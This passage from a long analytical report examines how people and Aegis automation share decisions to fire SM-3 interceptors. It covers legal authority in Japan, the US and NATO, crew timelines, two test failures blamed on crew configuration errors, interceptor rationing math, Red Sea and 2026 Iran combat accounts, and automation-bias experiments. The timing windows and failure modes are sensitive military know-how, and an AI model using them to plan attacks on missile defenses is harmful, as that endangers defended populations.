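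| Political approval during the missile's flight | Only for the interceptors that defend the homeland | No council meeting needed | None under an advance order |

Japanese politicians decide closest to the event and in the most detail. A minister dates the order and takes public responsibility for it, but the forces have little discretion if the attack differs from what the order describes. American civilian leaders exercise control through rules of engagement, which the secretary of defense approves. These rules can cover many more situations, but the ones that would show who may fire aren't public. NATO's governments made one large decision in 2012 and have since influenced the decision to launch mainly through plans and policy.

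The narrow scope of the Japanese order matters most when a missile is aimed somewhere other than Japan. If North Korea fired a missile over Japan at Guam, an American territory about 3,400 kilometers away, it would be in flight for more than 16 minutes. An American destroyer could engage it under authority that the regional commander had already delegated. A Japanese destroyer alongside, with the same track and a similar interceptor, could not fire under an order like that of May 2023, because the missile would not fall on Japan.

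Japan's lawmakers have since added another legal basis for an intercept. *Framework for Activities of the SDF and Others*, from the Japanese Ministry of Defense's 2019 white paper, explains that the forces may respond to an attack on a close partner if it threatens Japan's survival. But the government must first recognize such a situation, and the Diet must in principle approve the order to act beforehand. Unless Japan's leaders had done this before the launch, the Japanese captain would probably have to let the missile pass.

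## What the crew decides between warning and launch

An American destroyer's crew may still have several decisions to make even when it has standing authority to fire, a good track and tested rules. In the earlier example, a missile flies 1,000 kilometers toward port P while a forward radar tracks it. The first fire-control solution comes 2.5 minutes after the missile's launch, the last useful moment to fire an SM-3 is 5.5 minutes, and the missile lands at 9.4 minutes. Suppose the crew fires at 3.5 minutes.

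| Minutes after the missile's launch | Step | What the computers supply | What the crew can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.5 | Accept the cue | A launch report, a remote track and an area to search | Where the radar looks, and whether to rely on the remote track |
| Before 2.5 | Check the track | Estimated position, speed and identity | The identity label |
| From 2.5 | Confirm the impact point | A predicted impact point | Whether to wait for a better prediction |
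| From 2.5 | Choose the ship and interceptors | A firing solution and, on some ships, a preferred shooter | The type and number of interceptors |
| 3.5 | Authorize the launch | A recommended time to fire | Whether to fire, wait or hold |
| 3.5 to 6.5 | Break off | Steering commands to the interceptor | Whether to destroy the interceptor |
| 6.5 to 7 | Judge the result | Sensor data on what is still flying | Whether to fire again or warn another unit |

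Public accounts don't describe the SM-3 console in enough detail to show how this information appears on the screen or which sailor has to act on each item.

### From the cue to the launch order

According to DOT&E, C2BMC sends tracks to Aegis to cue its sensors and to support engagements. A crew can accept a poor track as a cue because the worst result is a few seconds of searching empty sky, but firing on one can waste an interceptor.

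The software also limits what a crew can shoot at. Before the Navy used an SM-3 to destroy a failing satellite in February 2008, engineers had to modify Aegis to report the satellite as an engageable track and identify it as a valid target, according to a May 2008 CSIS briefing on the program.

Once the track has a hostile label and a predicted impact point, the crew can act on the prediction or wait for a better one. If the radar measures the missile's position at a steady rate, and the errors are independent, the error in its estimated speed falls with tracking time t roughly as

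σᵥ ∝ t^(−3/2)

Doubling the tracking time cuts the error in the predicted impact point to about 35 percent of its earlier value, so an uncertainty of 20 kilometers after one minute falls to about 7 kilometers after two. The crew could then tell whether the missile is heading for the port or for open water nearby. But the extra minute uses a third of the decision window, and it does not correct a misaligned radar.

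When several ships can engage the same missile, someone must decide which one fires. In a July 2009 test, three ships tracked the same target and each developed a fire-control solution, according to a Missile Defense Agency release that the Congressional Research Service reprints. Only the crew of USS Hopper fired. In combat, three uncoordinated crews with good solutions could fire six interceptors at one missile.

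Newer Aegis software includes the Distributed Weighted Engagement Scheme, which picks a preferred shooter when several ships could engage the same missile. Two destroyers used it in a February 2015 exercise, tracking three real targets and firing simulated SM-3s at them. DOT&E concluded that the scheme could choose between two ships to reduce wasted interceptors while still covering every threat. The office did not explain how the scheme weighs one ship against another, or whether a captain can overrule it.

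The 2008 CSIS briefing argues for leaving the decision to fire with the ship, partly because it has the most accurate tactical information. That argument is weaker now, because a crew using engage on remote may have no track of its own, and a headquarters ashore can see the same remote data.

### After the interceptor leaves

The crew has less control once the interceptor is in the air, and none in the last seconds, when the kinetic vehicle steers itself.

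Before that, the crew may be able to break off the engagement by destroying its own missile in flight, as sailors did in the simulator at the Navy's Aegis school. For SM-3, the best public evidence that a ship can do this comes from an apparent accident in June 2017, discussed below. The public record does not establish how late in the flight this remains possible. In the worked example, a crew that lost or destroyed its interceptor within two minutes of firing could still launch another before the 5.5-minute deadline.

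As the earlier calculation showed, a crew that waits to learn whether the first shot hit can't fire a second SM-3 in time, but its judgment can still help a ship or battery near the port. If the crew decides at 7 minutes that the interceptor missed, the incoming missile is 2.4 minutes from the port. Based on the earlier estimates for terminal interceptors, the ship or battery would have about 80 seconds to prepare before its first chance to launch. In a similar case, during a November 2015 test of overlapping defenses, an SM-3 failed in flight and an Army THAAD battery intercepted the target, according to a GAO report that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

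Alternatively, the crew can fire two interceptors at the start. DOT&E reported that in September 2013 a cruiser fired the first salvo of two SM-3s at a live target. The first interceptor hit, and the second had a rocket motor failure. If the faulty missile had launched first, the other would still have intercepted the target.

### Consent, veto and configuration

People influence this sequence in three ways. The first is active consent, which the Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM settings all require before anything launches. The second is supervision with a veto, as in Auto-Special, where the system launches unless a person stops it once the tactical action officer has turned the key. The third is configuration, which includes the labels, parameters, doctrine statements, radar modes and data links that determine what happens after a person consents or declines to intervene.

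The same sailor may consent to a shot, supervise an engagement and configure the system within a minute, but the mistakes differ. Someone giving consent can approve the wrong shot. A supervisor can notice a bad engagement too late. A configuration error can go unnoticed for hours and then cause a correct decision to fail.

A commander ashore exercising command by negation also depends on the crew. The veto is "almost always a voice order", according to the 2008 CSIS briefing, so it works only if a sailor hears it and stops the launch.

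The Fire Inhibit Switch, the physical control described most fully in public sources, apparently blocks all missile launches at once, so a crew fighting off cruise missiles could not use it to hold back only the SM-3s. To do that, the crew would have to change a rule, an engagement setting or a track's label in the software.

The 2008 briefing is another clue about whether Aegis can launch an SM-3 automatically. It lists "Auto-BMD" among the program's test achievements, next to simultaneous engagements of air and ballistic targets and a new steering system for the kinetic vehicle. The last two match the Congressional Research Service's description of the April 26, 2007, test, so Aegis probably had some kind of automatic mode for ballistic missiles by then. The briefing doesn't define "Auto-BMD", so it is unclear whether a person still had to approve the launch.

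### A wrong setting on USS Lake Erie

On December 7, 2006, the cruiser USS Lake Erie was to fire at two targets almost simultaneously, using an SM-3 against a ballistic missile launched from Kauai and an SM-2 against a stand-in for an attacking aircraft. The ship detected and tracked its targets, but the SM-3 failed to launch.

The Missile Defense Agency (2006) announced the same day that "an incorrect system setting" aboard the cruiser had prevented the fire-control system from launching the interceptor. Officials held back the SM-2 because the test was mainly meant to fire both missiles close together. Both targets fell into the ocean. Lieutenant General Henry Obering, the agency's director, later attributed the failure to human error, according to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. An operator had selected the wrong setting for the test.

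The Pentagon's testers agreed. DOT&E's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (Aegis BMD)*, its report for fiscal 2006, attributes the failure to a "warfighter procedural error". The following year's report, DOT&E's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)*, refers to improperly entered fire-control parameters. So the explanation is well established, although none of these accounts identifies which setting was wrong. They also don't say whether the crew noticed the problem while the target was in flight, or could have fixed it in time. In an attack like the one on port P, a crew would have at most three minutes to find the error, correct it and fire.

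The response included training and a software change, which DOT&E expected to prevent the problem from recurring. DOT&E did not describe the software change. The program had used its last target of that type and had to find another before it could test again. In the repeat test on April 26, 2007, an SM-3 and an SM-2 both hit their targets.

### A friendly label on USS John Paul Jones

The second case is less certain. On the evening of June 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-3 Block IIA, then in development, at a medium-range target launched from Kauai. The ship had tracked the target with its own radar. The Missile Defense Agency's announcement, *Aegis Missile Defense Test Conducted* (2017), gave no cause and stated only that "a planned intercept was not achieved."

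A month after the failed test, Military Times' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* (2017) reported an explanation from one unnamed source familiar with the test. According to the source, a tactical datalink controller, the sailor who maintains encrypted data exchanges with other ships and aircraft, had accidentally identified the target as friendly, and the SM-3 then destroyed itself in flight.

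No official account confirms the mislabeling, but the official findings are consistent with it. Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, the agency's director, did not comment on the sailor but told Military Times that investigators had ruled out the interceptor and the Aegis combat system as the root cause. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a review of the agency's work in fiscal 2017, reports that the failure review board found no fault in the interceptor's design or performance, and that the Navy was considering changes to its tactics, techniques and procedures because of the board's findings. This suggests the cause was something the crew did or the procedures allowed.

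GAO doesn't describe the proposed changes, and the public record doesn't show whether the Navy adopted them. In October 2018 a destroyer with the same version of Aegis hit a medium-range target with a Block IIA, again using its own radar. DOT&E treats that success as proof that engineers had fixed a different problem, a motor that failed to ignite in a January 2018 test. It doesn't mention crew procedures.

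Thomas Karako, a missile defense specialist at CSIS, told Military Times it was good that the failure "wasn't a technology issue". His comment is fair as far as the interceptor goes, but if the newspaper's account is right, one label from a sailor whose main job was running data links was enough to destroy it on its way to a real target. Druggan said in his CSIS interview that Wayne Meyer did not want a single point of failure in the equipment or among the people, so the watch stations have some redundancy. In this case, either nobody else noticed the label or nobody could correct it in time.

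The designers probably intended an interceptor to self-destruct when its target is labeled friendly. This makes sense in air defense, where a crew may realize after firing that the track is an allied aircraft. A friendly ballistic missile heading for a defended port is much harder to imagine, so against ballistic missiles the safeguard protects little and can prevent an intercept. A designer could require a second person to confirm the label before an SM-3 self-destructs, which would add a few seconds. Nothing public indicates whether Aegis does this.

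### Which choices change the outcome

Crew error caused at least one and probably two of the nine failures in the 41 SM-3 test attempts counted earlier. Both were configuration problems. The Lake Erie's crew tried to fire but could not, and the John Paul Jones's crew had fired correctly before somebody apparently changed the target's label.

Tests seldom reveal whether a crew would hold fire on something it should not attack, because the organizers launch the target for the crew to shoot down and the crew has no reason to refuse. The test record is therefore much better evidence about whether crews can operate the system than about whether they would choose the right targets.

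A crew can alter the result by withholding fire, changing the identity label, ceasing to rely on a remote track, waiting for a better impact prediction, or sending two interceptors where the plan called for one. Each choice is most valuable when the crew has information that the computers don't have. For example, the captain may have a message that a foreign government has announced a satellite launch or that an ally is testing a missile that day.

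Other choices mostly confirm what the system has already calculated. Nobody in the combat information center can recalculate the intercept point by hand, and the crew has little reason to change a recommended firing time unless they want to wait for better data. Consent to fire is often one of these choices. If the track meets every criterion the captain approved and the sailor has no other information, the sailor can refuse the shot but has no particular grounds to. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's advice, makes refusal even less likely.

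Requiring consent can still prevent a bad launch in such a case, because the crew may receive a late message or notice a wrong label before giving it. How much the pause helps depends on whether anyone has time to use it.

### Rationing interceptors in a raid

With ten missiles in the air at once, a three-minute window leaves 18 seconds for each. If a manual shot takes 40 seconds, as in the earlier example of calls to headquarters, a crew engaging them one at a time would fire at four before the window closed. To engage all ten, the crew would have to prepare several shots together or let the computer do more of the work. How well Aegis performs in large raids is uncertain. DOT&E noted in its fiscal 2018 report that flight tests and simulations had not covered all the raid sizes the military expected.

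The ship may also have too few interceptors. Suppose it has 12 SM-3s, the ten missiles are heading for equally important places, and each shot has the 78 percent chance of success used earlier. The crew has to commit before seeing any results.

| Plan | Interceptors fired | Missiles expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two at each of six missiles, none at the other four | 12 | 4.3 |
| One at each missile | 10 | 2.2 |
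| Two at each of two missiles, one at each of the other eight | 12 | 1.9 |

A standing rule of firing two interceptors at each missile is sensible against a single attacker but gives the worst result here. The first interceptor fired at any missile prevents 0.78 of a hit on average. The second prevents only 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, because it matters only if the first one misses. A crew with one interceptor left may have to choose between a second shot at a missile aimed at place A and the only shot at a missile aimed at place B. The second shot at A's missile is better only if A is worth more than 1/0.22, or about 4.5, times as much as B.

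A crew can learn from a ranked list of defended places that A matters more than B, but not that it matters 4.5 times as much. For that, the crew would also need the planners' scores or a rule already derived from them. It is unlikely to work this out during the raid. Its most useful task may be identifying the missiles that will land harmlessly, since each one frees at least one interceptor.

The captain also has to think about the next raid, because the ship has to go to port for more SM-3s. Swicker estimated that a full reload would take one long day with two cranes working. Each SM-3 also takes up a launch cell that could hold a single-purpose missile for another job, so carrying more SM-3s leaves less room for those missiles.

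The same arithmetic applies to an interceptor kept in reserve. Firing it now as a second shot prevents an expected 0.17 hits, while saving it for a later missile that nobody else can engage prevents 0.78. If the targets are of equal value, saving it is better whenever the chance of such a missile arriving before the ship can reload is above 22 percent. That chance has to be estimated from intelligence, not radar, about how many missiles the enemy has left and whether it means to use them. The captain's latest intelligence may be what the staff ashore believed before the raid began.

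## What crews have done in combat from 2023 to 2026

From late 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at merchant ships and the warships protecting them. This was the first use of anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat. Unlike crews in a test, Aegis crews in the Red Sea could not be sure that a target was coming or that they were meant to shoot it down. In 2026 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces and, according to NATO, at Turkey. Officers' accounts of these engagements are the best public evidence of how much time a crew has in combat.

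### Nine to twenty seconds

The destroyer USS Mason first encountered these missiles on November 26, 2023, in the Gulf of Aden, just after its sailors captured five pirates. Its captain, Commander Justin Smith, told Epstein (*A US Navy captain was in disbelief*) that he was shocked anyone was firing at them. The crew detected the missiles and made sure the system was ready to engage, but the missiles fell into the sea several miles away. Epstein mentions no shot from the Mason, which suggests the crew held fire.

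When the CBS program *60 Minutes* visited his ship in February 2024, Smith said the ship could detect the missiles one to two minutes out, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, gave the same range.

In May 2024, Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney described to reporters the steps the crew took before firing at a missile (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The crew asked whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship could engage it, then made sure that nobody was out on deck, where a launch could injure them. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," Robertson said.

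The two captains gave similar times, but they may have been timing different things. Smith was describing his own decision, and Robertson a procedure that involved several people. Neither time is the missile's flight time. According to the CBS report, some Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles can hit targets up to about 300 miles (480 kilometers) away, and by the earlier formula a missile coasts for about five minutes over that distance.

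The figures are close to the time that the geometry of a terminal shot allows. In the earlier example of a ship defending itself, the last useful launch came 28 seconds before impact. If the ship detects the missile one minute out and needs 20 seconds to settle the track, the crew has 12 seconds left. If it detects the missile two minutes out, the crew has 72 seconds. In that case, Smith's 9 to 15 seconds may cover only the captain's part of the work, or he may have wanted to fire early enough to leave time for a second shot.

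Other officers gave less exact times. *Inside the US Navy's frontline fight against the Houthis* quotes Lieutenant Junior Grade James Rodney, who worked in the combat information center of USS Gravely, as saying that the crew could have seconds or minutes, but not "much more than minutes." Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier strike group, told Bertrand that his ships got little warning, especially of ballistic missiles. But he told CBS that a Houthi surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack. A crew that knew this pattern could prepare well before the radar detected a missile, although the drone did not prove that one was coming.

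### Who decided, and on what authority

The crews made the decision to fire in the combat information center, according to the CBS report. Smith described it as the captain's decision. Robertson said the speed of the missiles required complete confidence in his tactical action officers and the rest of the watch, which suggests he didn't expect to approve every shot himself. This would fit the written delegation described earlier. Neither man said who gave the order in any particular engagement.

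None of these officers described calling a superior for permission. The call ashore in the earlier example took 100 seconds, several times longer than the whole procedure aboard the Carney. Crews did sometimes consult other ships. In *US Navy faces its most intense combat since World War II*, Gambrell reports from USS Laboon that sailors might have seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire.

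Cooper said his forces were exercising their right of self-defense. Self-defense covers a missile aimed at the destroyer, but he also said that the overwhelming majority of the attacks were on merchant ships under various flags. A captain would need rules of engagement that covered those ships in order to protect them. Someone must have set those rules beforehand, because crews had only seconds to act, but the officers don't quote them in their accounts.

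The crews had also rehearsed their actions. Robertson told Stancy, in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, that "we were doing all of our pre-planned responses" and that the systems did what their designers intended. He didn't say whether those responses were sequences of orders that sailors carried out by hand or whether they included doctrine statements that start part of the engagement automatically.

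Identifying a ballistic missile was apparently one of the easier tasks. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile leaving Yemen at high speed was unmistakable, whereas drones "just act like airplanes," and an airplane may be friendly. The crew then mostly had to judge where the missile would land and whether an interceptor could reach it. Sometimes the right decision was to do nothing, as on the days Robertson recalled when the Houthis launched something and nothing reached the Red Sea.

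People ashore influenced these decisions too. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that Robertson said Aegis performed differently in the morning and the evening. The Carney's sailors sent data to specialists in the United States, who checked the system's performance and configuration and helped the crew adapt it to the conditions. The captain still decided whether to fire, but the quality of the track he saw depended partly on settings he and the specialists worked out together.

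### Protecting someone else's territory

A crew firing SM-3s to defend another country, rather than its own ship, usually has minutes instead of seconds, but the captain can't rely on the right of self-defense.

Carney's crew fought in the Red Sea and helped defend Israel in April 2024 on the same deployment. The Navy's awards differed between the two missions. Carney's sailors received the Combat Action Ribbon for a Red Sea engagement. The crew of USS Arleigh Burke, which shot down Iranian missiles from the eastern Mediterranean in 2024 and 2025, became eligible for the Armed Forces Service Medal, according to Task & Purpose. That medal is for operations in which a unit meets "no foreign armed opposition."

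### The missile of March 4, 2026

The fullest official timeline of such a defense comes from the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026. On March 4 a ballistic missile from Iran crossed Iraq and Syria on its way to Turkey, and NATO shot it down. Colonel Martin O'Donnell, the spokesman for NATO's military headquarters, described the sequence the next day. In less than ten minutes, according to O'Donnell (2026), in *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture*, NATO personnel took these steps:

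1. They identified the missile as a threat.
2. They confirmed its trajectory.
3. They alerted missile defenses on land and at sea.
4. They launched an interceptor.

He later gave a Turkish journalist a slightly different version. In Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week’s Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey*, the ten minutes cover "detection, tracking, interception and destruction." In his first version, they ended when the interceptor launched, probably a few minutes before the missile was destroyed.

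A rough calculation supports the second version, or the first if the time involved was well under ten minutes. One analyst suggested that the missile came from Iran's Damghan base, about 1,700 kilometers from Incirlik, the Turkish air base that some reports named as the target. A minimum-energy flight over that distance lasts about 12 minutes, including a 90-second burn. Under the assumptions of the earlier SM-3 example, the interceptor would have to launch within about 8.4 minutes of the missile's launch. If a sensor had tracked the missile from burnout and supplied a fire-control solution at 2.5 minutes, the crew would have had nearly six minutes to decide.

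Ten minutes is far longer than a Red Sea captain had, but the time spent deciding could have been much shorter. O'Donnell did not divide the ten minutes among the steps, so we don't know how long anyone spent on the decision. Confirming the trajectory might have included a discussion between commanders, or it might have taken only the seconds a computer needed to refine its prediction.

The official accounts also do not mention the ship. NATO (2026) stated only that the alliance had identified, tracked and intercepted the missile. The claim that an American ship intercepted it comes from an unnamed US military source, quoted by the journalist Michael Weiss and cited in Turkish Minute (2026). Several other details are equally uncertain.

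| | What NATO or Turkey stated | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | From Iran | From the Damghan base, in one analyst's view |
| Target | Turkey | Incirlik air base or the Kürecik radar |
| Defender | NATO defenses, which Turkey placed in the eastern Mediterranean | A US Navy ship |
| Interceptor | Type not given | SM-3 |
| Debris | Fell in Hatay province, with no casualties | Probably came from the interceptor |

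A destroyer could plausibly have intercepted the missile with an SM-3. The missile probably spent most of its flight high above the atmosphere, and American destroyers had used SM-3s from the same waters before. But neither NATO nor Turkey has confirmed this, so the engagement can't establish how an Aegis crew obtained permission to fire.

The target is also in dispute. Weiss's source named Incirlik, a Turkish base that hosts American forces. Other analysts pointed to Kürecik, the early warning radar that supports NATO's missile defense, because Iran had already attacked radars in the Gulf. Middle East Eye, citing Turkish sources, reported that Iran might have been testing how NATO would respond around both sites. The sites are roughly 250 kilometers apart, so an accurate track should have distinguished between them. NATO has not published the predicted impact point.

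Iran denied firing at Turkey and said that it respected Turkish sovereignty. *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (Toksabay and Gumrukcu, 2026) describes the denial slightly differently, reporting that Tehran denied authorizing such launches and proposed a joint investigation. An unauthorized missile would look the same on radar as a deliberate attack. Turkey's defenders could act on where the missile was heading without knowing who had ordered the launch, though the difference mattered a great deal to the governments deciding how to respond.

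The commander of NATO's Air Command immediately raised the alliance's missile defense posture and recommended keeping it at that level. The supreme commander agreed, and the North Atlantic Council backed the decision the next day. In a statement, O'Donnell identified the officer who changed the posture but did not say who authorized the shot.

More intercepts followed on March 9, 13 and 30. Turkish officials said that NATO defenses stopped the second missile over the eastern Mediterranean and that debris fell in Gaziantep province. After the fourth, Turkey's defense ministry said the missile had entered Turkish airspace before NATO shot it down. If the ministry meant "airspace" literally, an SM-3 probably didn't make the intercept, because it works only above the atmosphere. But the ministry may have meant only that the missile was over Turkey.

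The first intercept is the better test of how people respond to a new kind of attack, because by the second, crews could expect another missile might come and NATO had already raised its readiness. Even at the first, however, the war was already under way and crews were reasonably prepared. NATO has published no comparable timeline for the later intercepts that would show whether experience made the decision faster.

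### Long deployments and limited magazines

Crews may wait months before making a decision that takes seconds. USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returned to Hawaii in September 2026 after 300 days at sea. It had led air and missile defense for the USS Abraham Lincoln's carrier strike group and provided ballistic missile defense during the Iran war, according to Seapower Magazine's *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment* (2026). Hlad (2026) reports in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* that the destroyer fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones.

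The crew spent 40 days in combat and about 260 days on other work, including a naval blockade and a passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Captain Casey Mahon, the commanding officer, spoke of the "pressures and complexities" of the missions and said the crew had met every challenge. He didn't describe individual decisions to fire or how tired the watchstanders were when they made them.

Two other destroyers in the group stayed out even longer, USS Spruance for 357 days and USS Michael Murphy for 346 (Ellis-Jones, 2026, *Destroyer That Has Been Deployed Longer Than Any Since WWII Returns Home*). The Navy had long treated seven months as normal, but its top officer has told sailors to expect at least ten. Nieberg (2026), in *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home after 10 months at sea*, links the long deployments to press reports and congressional inquiries about living conditions and mental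 health aboard the carrier Abraham Lincoln. The inquiries about the carrier are a reason to worry about the destroyers' watch teams too, but they don't show that fatigue changed any decision to fire.

The commodore in charge of the destroyers in the Red Sea told Gambrell that crews faced the threat on "every single watch," some for more than seven months. The Mason spent 215 days within range of Houthi weapons. Moises Diaz, a petty officer who stood watch on its bridge, told USNI News that the early days were tense but launch alerts became "an everyday rhythm."

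A crew that has handled many alerts knows what to do and is less likely to panic, but it may also start treating a strange track as one more false alarm. Sand and heat in the Red Sea can produce false tracks that race toward the ship and vanish. A former destroyer captain warned Ziezulewicz that sailors drop these tracks so often that they "could end up dropping a missile."

The number of interceptors also affects whether a crew fires. By February 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles in the Red Sea, some costing as much as $4 million. Robertson said the Carney did not have "an endless pew-pew-pew magazine," so his crew used the ship's five-inch gun against targets that moved predictably enough. This saved missiles for faster threats but let some targets come closer. The crew had to judge early which targets they could safely leave for the gun.

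How the Petersen's crew rationed its interceptors is less clear. U.S. Central Command's *Frank E. Petersen Jr. Participates In Operation Epic Fury* (2026) shows the ship firing Standard Missiles on February 28 but doesn't identify their type or targets. The Navy's account of the deployment lists 45 replenishments at sea and the exact number of gallons of fuel transferred, but not how many interceptors the ship fired or had left. The omission is understandable, since an enemy could use those numbers to plan the next raid.

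### What the combat record leaves out

Official accounts give little detail about how people and computers divided the work. The U.S. Navy's story about the Carney's ten-hour fight on October 19, 2023, credits training and teamwork for the crew's success, but doesn't state which steps were automatic or which Aegis setting the crew used. The Navy also released a photograph taken that day of Robertson in the combat information center, but blotted out the screens, as Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat* notes.

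Close calls are just as hard to interpret. On January 30, 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of USS Gravely before the ship's rapid-fire gun, its last line of defense, destroyed it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound would cover that distance in about six seconds. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that a defense official declined to say why the ship had not stopped the missile farther out. An earlier interceptor may have missed, the crew may have detected the missile late, or someone may have hesitated, and each explanation would lead to a different conclusion about human judgment.

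Press reports can also misidentify the weapon. USNI News (2024) reported that the Carney shot down drones with SM-3s on October 19, which can't be right because drones fly far below the altitudes where SM-3 works. An unnamed source's claim that an SM-3 stopped the missile on March 4 is therefore uncertain.

The success rate is also uncertain. CBS reported that four American warships had shot down more than a dozen anti-ship ballistic missiles by February 2024, but not how many they had tried to hit. Even if crews had stopped 13 out of 13, the true failure rate could be as high as about 20 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With four out of four, as in the publicly reported intercepts over Turkey, the upper limit is slightly more than 50 percent. These calculations assume that the shots were independent and that no failures were left out.

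The raids were also more spread out than their totals suggest. On October 19 the Carney faced 19 threats in ten hours, an average of about one every half hour. Some probably arrived close together, but the raid was still far less concentrated than the earlier example of ten ballistic missiles within three minutes. The Red Sea engagements are strong evidence that a trained crew can respond to a missile within seconds, but much weaker evidence about raids large enough to overwhelm a crew.

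A hit also doesn't prove that the crew made a good decision. A crew might destroy a missile that would have landed harmlessly in the sea and record the engagement as a success. The mistake would waste an interceptor and probably never become public. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft in December 2024, and a mistake of that kind is much harder to hide.

Correct decisions to hold fire seldom make the news either. The public knows about the Mason's first encounter because its captain gave an interview. At 4 a.m. one day in February 2024, alarms woke the crew of the carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower over a drone they then judged harmless. That incident became public because CNN had a reporter on board. To measure judgment properly, an analyst would need to know about every track that looked threatening, including the ones crews ignored, and what each object turned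 out to be.

The Navy may have much of this information. Smith sent about five terabytes of data from the Mason to the Navy's surface warfare center in California. Analysts there can now give ships feedback within about 72 hours, down from 55 days. His crew also replayed its engagements for sailors from another destroyer to show how it had set up the system. Those recordings could show when the first fire-control solution appeared, which rules were active, and how long each person took to act.

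## How reliable human judgment is in these minutes

Asking a person to approve a launch uses up part of the decision window. This is worthwhile if the person often stops launches that the computer was wrong to propose and seldom stops or delays the right ones. One recent experiment and several well-documented accidents give some idea of how people perform, but nearly all of this evidence concerns aircraft.

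### Trust, attention and awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, they follow the system's wrong advice. Under the invented rule for port P, a crew would make an error of omission by ignoring a missile whose predicted impact point fell just outside the 20-kilometer circle, and an error of commission by approving two SM-3s against a missile bound for open sea. People can also disregard a system that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

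People become less able to notice rare events as a watch goes on, an effect called vigilance decrement. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defense center, raised the problem with Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that Vane asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Aegis crews on peacetime patrol wait even longer, since they can go weeks without tracking a ballistic missile.

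Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. People often don't notice that they have lost it, because a mistaken understanding can feel as complete as a correct one.

Better automation can make these problems worse, because crews get little practice at catching the computer's errors when it rarely makes them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

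### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment with 236 future Army officers, all cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets looked at pictures of ten aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, and the later pictures hid more of the identifying features. After most answers, the cadets received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

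On the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures understate how readily participants followed bad advice, because the advice was right in roughly half of those trials. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians an 18.2 percent chance.

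The researchers think military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The civilians' score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, though five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

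The experiment provides less evidence about people who reject good advice. The researchers counted such rejections in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it, because the civilian total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice (702 people, five pictures each, 45 percent of them with AI advice, or about 1,580). The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

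The experiment's time limits resemble the 9 to 20 seconds that the captain of USS Carney described. But the cadets were not under fire, looked at one aircraft at a time, and had not spent months on watch. Their adviser was also wrong about half the time. If Lyell and Coiera are right, sailors using a system that is nearly always correct could accept bad advice more often than the cadets did. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

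### Four shootdowns

In the accidents below, the first mistake was sometimes the crew's and sometimes the machine's.

| Accident | What the system showed | What people concluded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | A civilian aircraft, climbing | A military aircraft, descending | Iran Air 655 lost with all 290 people aboard |
| Patriot, March 2003 | A missile of the kind that homes in on radars | The battery was under attack | British Tornado lost, two dead |
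| Patriot, April 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The launchers should get ready | US Navy F/A-18 lost, pilot dead |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Anti-ship cruise missiles | US Navy F/A-18 lost, both crew ejected |

USS Vincennes, an early Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. Kahn and colleagues (2024) conclude that Aegis worked correctly but that the crew "did not seem to recognize" what it showed. In their 2026 paper, they go further and write that the crew rejected the system's output.

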